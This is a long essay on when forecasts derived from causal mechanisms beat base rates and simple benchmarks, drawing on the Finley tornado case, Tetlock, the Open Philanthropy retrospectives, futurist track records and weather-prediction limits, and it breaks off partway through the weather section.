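# Forecasts from Causal Mechanisms: What Separated the Successes from the Failures

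## What a mechanism-based forecast is and how it is scored

A mechanism-based forecast is derived from a causal account of how a system works. An engineer makes one by calculating from the traffic load and the strength of the steel that a bridge will fail within ten years. An insurer who instead looks up how many bridges of that age have failed is using a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among past cases that the forecaster judges similar. Most practical forecasting mixes the two, which becomes difficult when they disagree.

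Some mechanism-based forecasts correctly warned of events that no record of past cases would have suggested. Others, with reasoning that seemed just as good, did worse than a guess that nothing would change. Five features might explain the difference: a well-measured mechanism, a short horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about), sound reasoning about exponential growth, no missing feedback (an effect of a change that speeds up or slows down the change itself), and incentives for forecasters to be right. Testing these explanations against real cases requires defining some terms and choosing a way to score forecasts.

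### One question, three forecasts

Suppose a phone's battery is at 100 percent at 8 a.m. and 60 percent at noon, and its owner wants to know when it will run out.

The owner could use a base rate. On most working days in the past month, the phone died at about nine in the evening, so the forecast is nine. This takes no knowledge of batteries. The owner could also extrapolate the trend. The phone lost 40 points in four hours, or ten an hour, so the other 60 will last until six.

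The owner could instead reason from the mechanism. The battery holds 15 watt-hours, of which 9 remain. The morning's drain of 1.5 watts came from a map app that is now off, and the idle phone draws half a watt. A two-hour video call at two o'clock will draw 3 watts. Idling until two will use 1 watt-hour and the call will use 6. The remaining 2 watt-hours will run the idle phone for four hours, until eight.

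Extrapolating a trend is easy to confuse with forecasting from a mechanism, because both use details of this particular phone. Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the past will continue, without requiring the forecaster to know what it was, while a mechanism lets the forecaster work out when the trend should change. But a forecast from a mechanism can go wrong in more ways. The figure for the call may be off, and if the phone dims its screen once the charge falls below 20 percent, a feedback the owner left out, it will last longer than calculated. The textbook chapter *Forecasting data and methods* gives similar reasons for sometimes preferring pure extrapolation: forecasters may not understand the system, may be unable to measure the relationships in it, may find its inputs as hard to predict as the outcome itself, or may simply get more accurate forecasts by extrapolating.

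### The inside view and the outside view

The best-known argument for base rates comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated evidence about a particular case from evidence about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely on the particulars even when these are sparse and unreliable. One of their examples was a construction plan, which stays on schedule only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each problem is unlikely, but at least one may well happen. If there are ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. A forecaster who looks up how long such projects usually take accounts for the combined effect of these problems without having to think of any of them.

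*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team that Kahneman assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on decision making. After a year of work, the members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about comparable teams. Fox recalled that about 40 percent of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet his own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

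Judging a case by its own details became known as the inside view, and judging it by the record of similar cases as the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts in general. The curriculum story is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Kahneman says the close match was "surely a fluke" and the argument for the outside view has to rest on general grounds.

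The inside view is also a broader category than the mechanism-based forecast. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* counts "extrapolating current trends" as part of it. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives two examples of inside views. In one, a person adds up the steps of a project and gets six weeks. In the other, a person combines physics with knowledge of computing and concludes that the growth in the speed of single processors will break down around 2005. The curriculum team was much closer to the six-week planner. It knew how many chapters it had to write and how long the first two had taken, but it had no theory of what makes such projects stall. A bad record for inside views therefore doesn't show that mechanism-based forecasts do badly. People have since applied the terms "inside view" and "outside view" to so many other contrasts that some writers want to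 drop them, as *Inside vs. outside view* notes.

The outside view has its own weakness, because the base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses as the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor predicting the sales of a new book, who could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The sales figures don't determine which class to use. The widest class gives the most data but may have little in common with the new book, while the author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily fall outside their range.

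The choice of reference class matters little for a book, but for something new it can decide the whole forecast. *Inside/outside view* reports a complaint by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about "reference class tennis", in which one person forecasts the effects of the internet from the invention of agriculture, another forecasts them from television, and neither can persuade the other. Saying that the internet is more like television is a claim about what causes its effects. A base rate therefore usually includes some assumption about mechanism, which tends to go unexamined. Some questions have almost no reference class to choose from. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia.

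They did not tell forecasters to throw the details away. Their procedure starts from the forecaster's own estimate and pulls it toward the average of the class, and it pulls harder the less predictable such things are:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the editor could correctly pick the better seller in 80 percent of pairs. Kahneman and Tversky use the 80 percent to estimate ρ as roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. They admit that forecasts made this way will hardly ever predict something outside all past experience, but argue that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly calling many ordinary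 ones exceptional. This matters for mechanism-based forecasts because the celebrated ones are mostly forecasts of something exceptional.

### Benchmarks and the skill score

Predicting that July will be warmer than January is accurate and shows no talent. To credit a forecaster with anything, one needs a benchmark forecast, the simple forecast that a more elaborate one must beat. Three benchmarks do most of the work:

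- Climatology is the long-run average for a place and date, and weather forecasters use it as their standard.
- The random-walk forecast is that a quantity will stay at its present value. Meteorologists call it persistence.
- The constant-growth forecast adds the average past step to the present value. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* calls the model behind it a random walk with drift.

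These baselines are harder to beat than they sound. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than assuming no change.

Skill is the share of the benchmark's squared error that a forecast removes:

SS = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(benchmark)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared forecast errors. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the benchmark has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill, with no lower limit. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, includes a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts, none of them exactly right, with an MSE of 10. Forecasting the long-run average of 14 °C every day would have given an MSE of 50.8, so the skill is 1 − 10/50.8, or about 0.80.

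The opposite can happen too. A baker might see wheat prices jump and reasonably expect bread prices to follow. The price of bread is 100 and has been rising by about 1 a year, but the baker forecasts a rise of 3 a year.

| Year | Actual price | Baker | No change | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 103 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 102 | 106 | 100 | 102 |
| 3 | 104 | 109 | 100 | 103 |
| 4 | 105 | 112 | 100 | 104 |
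| Mean squared error | | 23.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The price of bread rose every year, as the baker had said, and even faster than before. The baker was never more than 7 percent off. But the forecast's skill against no change is 1 − 23.5/11.5 = −1.04, so assuming a flat price would have been closer, even though most people would say that the forecast came true. Its skill against constant growth is −46.

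A forecaster who chooses the benchmark can look good by picking a weak one. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, describes the generally accepted rule of using the most accurate naive method as the benchmark. Murphy adds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so many published skill scores would fall if forecasters had to use the mix as their benchmark.

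The choice of score matters because squaring errors gives a few large misses a great deal of weight. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises against mean squared error altogether. (The baker loses on plain average error too, by 4.5 to 3.) Armstrong also warns against judging a method by how well it fits the data used to build it. A causal story with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past data. The remedy is to test the model out of sample, on data that nobody used to build or fit it.

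### Coming true and beating the benchmark

An example from 1884 shows the difference between these two tests. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps used weather maps to forecast whether conditions in 18 districts favored tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6 percent of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2 percent. Finley was right in 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and missed another 23 tornadoes, so he made 95 errors, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have made 51. If each error counts as 1, Finley's skill is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86.

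Finley's forecasts were still clearly better than chance. He hit 28 tornadoes with 100 forecasts, and scattering those forecasts at random would have hit about two. Gilbert proposed a measure that counts only the hits beyond chance, which gives Finley 0.216, where zero means no skill. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted and subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, which gives 0.523.

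Replacing Finley's yes or no with a probability resolves much of the conflict. If he had given 28 percent wherever he said "tornado" and just under 1 percent everywhere else, his skill against "never a tornado" would have risen from −0.86 to about +0.16. This is generous, since he could not have known those percentages in advance. His maps did contain information, but the yes-or-no format overstated how certain it was. A mechanism-based forecast can fail in the same way when the forecaster has found a real cause but is far too sure of what will follow from it.

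### Conditional projections

The forecast that the phone would die at eight assumed that the video call would happen. The owner could instead have said that the phone will die at eight if the call goes ahead and at six the next morning if it does not. This is a conditional projection, a statement of what will happen if the inputs take specified values. Projections of global temperature for a given path of emissions are also conditional. An unconditional forecast includes a prediction of the inputs as well.

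Now suppose that the other party cancels the call and the phone dies at six the next morning. The unconditional forecast was ten hours off, and the conditional projection was exactly right. Both scores are fair because they measure different things. We can test whether someone understood the mechanism by putting in the inputs that actually occurred and comparing the result with the outcome. To test whether they could predict the future, we score the original forecast without correcting its inputs.

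Kahneman and Tversky observe that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, and then insist that "all bets are off" if conditions change. A change in conditions can excuse a missed forecast only if the forecaster stated beforehand that the forecast depended on those conditions.

### Four ways of being right

A forecast can be right in some respects and wrong in others. The baker correctly predicted that the price would rise, but predicted a rise of 12 points when it rose only 5. One can also read this as an error of timing, because the baker's forecast passes 105 before the end of the second year and the real price got there in the fourth. For anything that grows steadily, errors of size and timing describe the same gap, so whether "right but early" is a fair defense or a very generous one depends on how early the forecast was.

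The fourth respect is form, the way the development comes about. Bakeries might have kept the price at 100 and made the loaf smaller. Bread would then have become more expensive by weight, as the baker's reasoning implied, but the forecast did not describe smaller loaves and a table of prices would not show them. *Forecast verification* gives a similar example from weather, in which a model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The forecast gets poor standard scores, yet it may be very useful to whoever writes the public bulletin.

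From here on, a forecast is "vindicated" if the forecaster stated it before the outcome, specifically enough that events could have contradicted it, and if it came closer to what happened than the best simple benchmark available at the time. It is vindicated only in the respects in which it did better, so a forecaster can be vindicated on direction but not on timing. Nobody can compute a meaningful skill score for a one-off event, so the comparison has to rest on what a base rate or a no-change forecast would have implied. One vindication is also weak evidence about the method behind it, as Kahneman saw with the eight-year textbook. Judging a method takes a series of forecasts that includes the failures. Such a series is hard to assemble because of selection bias (distortion from picking cases in a way related to their outcome) and hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable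 once one knows it).

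## How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy finds that most arguments about how well people forecast ten or more years ahead are anecdotal. He observes that writers who think it can be done list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly.

The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) lists prescient predictions as evidence of a "formidable track record", including Arthur C. Clarke's vision of the iPad, Isaac Asimov's of online education and Douglas Adams's of ebooks. It also credits Ray Bradbury with predicting that people would reach Mars, on the grounds that robots have. A list of successes exaggerates how often the writers were right. Less obviously, it also misleads anyone who tries to learn a method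 from what the successes have in common.

### Why the failures have to be counted

Suppose a historian collects 20 famous forecasts that came true and finds that in 16 of them the forecaster had carefully measured the mechanism. These cases alone can't show whether careful measurement makes for good forecasts, because they include no failures. The historian then searches the archives and finds 180 failed forecasts from the same period.

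| | Vindicated | Failed | Share vindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism measured | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Mechanism not measured | 4 | 36 | 10% |

Forecasters took measurements in 80 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures, so those who measured did no better than those who didn't.

The same 20 successes could support opposite conclusions about measurement, depending on the failures. If 64 of the failures had involved measurement and 116 had not, 20 percent of the measured forecasts would have succeeded (16 of 80) against 3 percent of the others (4 of 120), and measurement would look very useful. If 176 of the failures had involved measurement and 4 had not, the figures would be 8 percent (16 of 192) and 50 percent (4 of 8), and measurement would look harmful.

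Nobody has an archive of every forecast ever made. Medical researchers have a similar problem with rare diseases, and they deal with it by comparing the patients they can find with a small sample of healthy people. This works for forecasts too, up to a point. Take the version in which measurement helps, and suppose the historian finds all 20 successes but only a quarter of the failures, 16 with measurement and 29 without. The success rates are now badly wrong, at 50 and 12 percent. But the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two groups, has not moved:

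all failures: (16/64) ÷ (4/116) = 7.25

a quarter of the failures: (16/16) ÷ (4/29) = 7.25

So a comparison of famous successes with famous failures can show which features go with success, but not how often forecasts succeed. This works only if a failure's chance of becoming famous doesn't depend on the feature. With forecasts it probably does, since a failed elaborate theory makes a better story than a failed hunch. If the historian finds half of the failures that used measurement and still only a quarter of those that didn't, the ratio drops to about 3.6, and measurement seems to have helped much less than it did.

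### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reviews old forecasts, even a complete set, already knows what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this knowledge in experiments published in 1975. He gave students a short passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so most of these students were given a false outcome. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

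| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from students told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students rated every ending, including the false ones, as more likely if they believed it had happened. The effect was smaller for some of the other events. The ending they had read also affected which facts in the passage they thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated it too likely.

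Knowing the outcome makes a correct forecast look easier than it was and a failed one look more foolish. The reasons that fit the outcome also stand out, so a reader can easily credit the forecaster with having relied on them. And readers give vague sentences a specific meaning. For example, Open Philanthropy's collection of forecasts includes one from 1964 that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. A reader today thinks of the internet, but "wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions, and the forecast comes true in a different decade depending on which is meant.

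Reading the original text is still a better way to classify a forecast than relying on its reputation. In 2013, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Jonah Sinick to study historical attempts to plan decades ahead, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. Sinick's first impression of *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 book on population and resources, was that its long-term predictions had mostly failed. After reading the book along with its critics and defenders, he concluded that many on both sides had misrepresented it and that none of its significant predictions had turned out to be wrong.

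Sinick's project also shows how hard it is to choose cases neutrally. He set aside the case of Leo Szilard, the physicist who arranged in 1936 to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. One of Sinick's reasons was that the chain reaction's destructive potential "seems pretty obvious". It may not have seemed obvious at the time, since in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Sinick also passed over Norman Rasmussen's 1975 analysis of nuclear reactor safety, in part because it contained many small predictions rather than a few salient ones. That made sense for MIRI, which wanted to learn about planning for AI, but many small predictions are much more useful for judging a method.

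### What larger samples found

The obvious remedy is to check every forecast in a fixed set of documents. Open Philanthropy paid the research firm Bryce Space and Technology to do this. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all with horizons of at least ten years, and could establish the outcomes of 435. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

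| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

(Two further methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Both kinds of trend analysis beat expert opinion by more than chance would explain. The evidence that extrapolation beats reasoning about causes is much weaker. The row closest to mechanism-based forecasting is "models", and there the gap between 48 and 38 percent could well be luck. Among the events that did happen, the models missed the date by 5.0 years on average, slightly less than the 5.4 years for quantitative trends.

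All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer carried out at the RAND Corporation in 1964. If that study was unusually bad, or its questions were unusually hard, the results make expert opinion as a whole look worse than it is. Success rates also differed between documents that used the same method. Quantitative trend forecasts succeeded 68 percent of the time in a NASA report on space and 20 percent of the time in a United Nations report on agriculture.

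Mullins also concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but her numbers do not support this. She calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, and the experts managed 17 percent after she removed some outliers. The shortfall was small enough to be chance, but a score below the guessing rate does not show that the experts did better than guessing.

Mullins found that forecasts succeeded about equally often at every horizon. The success rate was 34 percent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years, and 37 percent for more than 20 years. But her scoring rule allows more error in distant forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Her tables put the chance that a random guess succeeds at 12 percent for a ten-year forecast and 32 percent for a thirty-year one. The ten-year forecasts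 therefore succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would have, and the most distant group only slightly more often. So the similar success rates don't rule out a short horizon as a reason some forecasts succeed. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* summarizes an earlier study by the same firm, covering 2,092 technology forecasts. That study included short-term forecasts and found them more accurate.

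Finally, Mullins tried to use attributes such as method, subject and horizon to predict which forecasts would succeed. She tested every combination of up to four attributes and found no model that worked. But she accepted only models that explained about 80 percent of the variation in the errors, which is a very strict standard. A feature could explain far less than that and still make a real difference to accuracy.

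Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the analysts treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call a near miss. The analysts recorded a failure because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985, five years earlier than forecast.

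In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in 2002, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business scored best, and those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book by her own rule and found 38 percent accurate.

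It is hard to say whether 45 percent is good, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 what they expected. It is certainly much lower than Kahn and Wiener's apparent confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would accept roughly even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so Muehlhauser reasons that if the second list was less likely than the first, they must have given everything on the first list a probability above 83 percent.

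### Theory-driven experts against extrapolation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting his forecasts before the events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts for about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a governing party losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it, and the experts gave each a probability. Because the options were fixed in advance, Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing and with simple rules applied to the same questions.

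The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than algorithms that predicted more of the same. Tetlock then divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea and were quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many ideas and often changed direction mid-argument. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the algorithms as well, though not by much.

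Knowledge of the subject helped surprisingly little. The scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces from Tetlock's book imply that, one or two years ahead, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes in their own field and 14 percent outside it. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figure was about 13 percent in both cases. The probabilities experts gave in these longer forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points in their own field and 14 outside it.

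Tetlock's study is the best evidence from any large sample against forecasting from mechanisms, since a hedgehog's big idea is usually a theory of what causes what. But the forecasts that failed in it relied confidently on one theory without measured quantities. Theories about why regimes fall or economies stagnate rarely include such quantities, so a forecaster can't calculate from them how strongly or how soon a cause will act. The hedgehogs' certainty also made their forecasts less accurate, much as the yes-or-no format did for Finley's tornado forecasts. The foxes reasoned about causes too, but they considered several at once and were less sure of their conclusions.

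### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer the complaint that people only remember the futurists who were right. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can foresee such things. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, a title they had earned for their storytelling rather than their forecasts.

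The consultancy Arb Research then searched about a third of their nonfiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions and scored each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, while the last column of the table counts them as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without ambiguous cases | Share right if ambiguous cases count as wrong |
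|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

All three were wrong more often than right, though the Marginalian gives a different impression. In 1949, Clarke also expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by about 1983. But Karnofsky considers hit rates near one half respectable for casual predictions that were far from obvious. In 1964, for instance, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works.

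How near misses are scored matters most in the small groups of predictions that look most impressive. Of Asimov's difficult technology predictions that had a definite date, 5 were right, 1 was wrong and 4 were ambiguous. Karnofsky's count leaves out the ambiguous ones, which gives 83 percent right, while counting them as misses gives 50 percent.

A stricter critic of Karnofsky's essay points out that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict, and for predictions that a trend already under way would become more important. The critic also graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia, reading every prediction exactly as written. None of those with enough clear predictions to grade scored above 10 percent.

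The most extreme disagreement is about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. The critic checked the list Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to grade were correct, or 7 percent. The gap comes from what each man counted as a prediction and as a success, since it is too wide to be explained by disagreement about the history of technology.

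Graders can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract predictions from one of Asimov's articles and score them on Arb's scale. Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions several times because the model tended to score more harshly than Arb.

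Agreement on the hit rate would not settle whether the futurists did well, because that also depends on how hard the predictions were. To account for this, Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). But the raters were working decades later and knew the outcomes, which is the situation Fischhoff studied. Knowing the outcome would tend to make a hit look easier than it was, so the bias may have worked against the futurists. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and leaves readers to look at the predictions for themselves.

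Neither side's sample shows much about method. Karnofsky describes the Big Three's predictions as having little or no reasoning behind them. The critic looked for what accurate forecasters have in common and settled on deep knowledge of the subject, with Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s as a main example. This is plausible and fits the idea that a well-understood mechanism helps. But the critic picked these forecasters from memory, as people already known for being right, and admits that this could bias the result. Many executives at companies that Microsoft defeated presumably knew their subject too.

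### Counting false alarms

Critics of health and environmental regulation collect scares that came to nothing, while its defenders collect early warnings that governments ignored. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked the critics' cases for a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They examined the evidence on 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, meaning that a government had acted against a supposed hazard that turned out not to be one.

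Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms held up: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. In most of the other 84 cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled whether it was. In some, no government had regulated the supposed hazard, and in others the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

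This is good evidence that many warnings listed as discredited have not been discredited. But 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner started from alleged false alarms rather than all alarms. They also judged government decisions, so their count leaves out wrong forecasts where scientists warned of a danger that never appeared and the government did nothing. The report they wrote for, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, has its own selection problem, since most of its chapters are about hazards that proved real.

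### What the samples leave out

The larger samples support a few conclusions. Long-range forecasters have often been far too confident, and experts who rely on one theory tend to be less accurate than simple extrapolation. When graders are fairly lenient, between a sixth and a half of long-range forecasts come true. But none of the samples can show whether a forecast derived from a well-measured mechanism is more likely to succeed than other forecasts.

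One reason is that they contain few such forecasts, or few that anyone can identify. Mullins's rules excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. This removed only a handful of cases, since the documents rarely phrased forecasts that way, but it meant that nobody tested whether the stated cause had operated. Kahn and Wiener listed their 100 innovations without explanation. Grouping forecasts by method does not help much either, because "models" in Mullins's table covers everything from simulations of the world economy to population projections, with no record of how well anyone had measured the relationships inside them.

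Most long-range forecasts also came without probabilities. Forecasters whose predictions come true half the time are well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent. Some researchers try to infer the missing probabilities from words such as "likely", but people use the same word for very different probabilities. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

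Even a sample of clearly worded forecasts with probabilities would not show why some succeeded and others failed. Forecasters choose their own subjects, and those with well-measured mechanisms tend to forecast easier subjects over shorter periods. If their forecasts come true more often, the reason could be the measurement, the subject or the horizon. Separating these effects would require many forecasts of the same quantity at different horizons, each compared with a simple benchmark.

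## Weather forecasts and the horizon at which physics stops helping

Every day, weather services forecast the same quantities one day ahead, two days ahead and so on, and they can compare each forecast with what happened and with climatology. Because they use the same physics at every horizon, these comparisons show how the horizon alone affects accuracy.

Weather forecasts up to about a week ahead are among the best mechanism-based forecasts. By about two weeks, a detailed forecast for a particular day is less accurate than the long-run average for that date. The laws of motion are the same on day 15 as on day 1, so something else must cause the decline.

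### From observations to a forecast

In the early 1900s, the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from current observations and the laws of physics. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how this proposal became numerical weather prediction, which works in three steps.

The first is to observe. Satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations measure temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, but they leave large gaps.

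Forecasters have to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere, including places without observations. They begin with a first guess, which is a forecast made a few hours earlier for the present moment, and correct it toward the new observations. The size of each correction depends on how reliable the first guess and the observations are. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C reads 12 °C. The best weight for the thermometer is 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4 °C. Weather centers do this for the whole globe at once and keep the winds, pressures and temperatures physically consistent with each other.

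The third step is to move the estimate forward in time. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations for motion, heat, the conservation of mass and the behavior of gases to calculate how fast conditions in each box are changing. It uses those rates to estimate conditions a few minutes later, then recalculates the rates and repeats. In 2016, the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had more than 900 million grid points and used time steps of 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast needed 1,920 of them. Approximate formulas estimate the average effect of clouds and gusts smaller than a box.

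The first serious attempt to calculate the weather from physics failed badly. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the pressure over central Europe had changed during six hours in May 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, more than the usual difference between a severe storm and fine weather, but the actual pressure had hardly changed. His equations were largely sound, but the winds and pressures he started from were slightly out of balance with each other, and the calculation turned this imbalance into an enormous false rise in pressure.

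In 1950, Jule Charney's group at Princeton ran simplified equations for the largest air movements on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, and the group tested the method on weather that had already happened. A team in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Bauer and his co-authors estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

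### How errors grow

Every forecast starts from a slightly wrong estimate of the present, and the errors grow. While they are small they grow roughly exponentially, so a forecast stays useful for

horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose a forecast puts a storm 50 km from its true position, the error doubles every three days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 400 km. The error reaches that limit after three doublings, or nine days. If better observations halve the initial error to 25 km, it takes four doublings, or twelve days. Each halving of the initial error adds one doubling time, or three days, to the useful length of the forecast. A 30-day forecast would need ten doublings and an initial error of about 400 meters.

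If errors grew at the same rate at every scale, a forecaster could always reach further ahead by measuring more precisely, although this would be expensive. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere does set a final limit. Palmer (2024) explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. The small errors then spread to larger scales.

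Suppose a weather model gives good forecasts for seven days, and its only fault is that it cannot represent anything smaller than its boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes some of the error, but the remaining errors are at smaller scales and grow twice as fast, so the improvement buys only 3.5 more days. The next halving buys 1.75 days. Even after infinitely many halvings, the horizon is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

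Lorenz's argument depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If energy fell off steeply enough toward smaller scales, errors there would not grow faster than at larger scales, and the limit on prediction would disappear. His model was also very simple. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to it is that its equation describes only two-dimensional flow.

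Full weather models show a similar pattern, however. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, found that error growth in their simulations closely followed this equation:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

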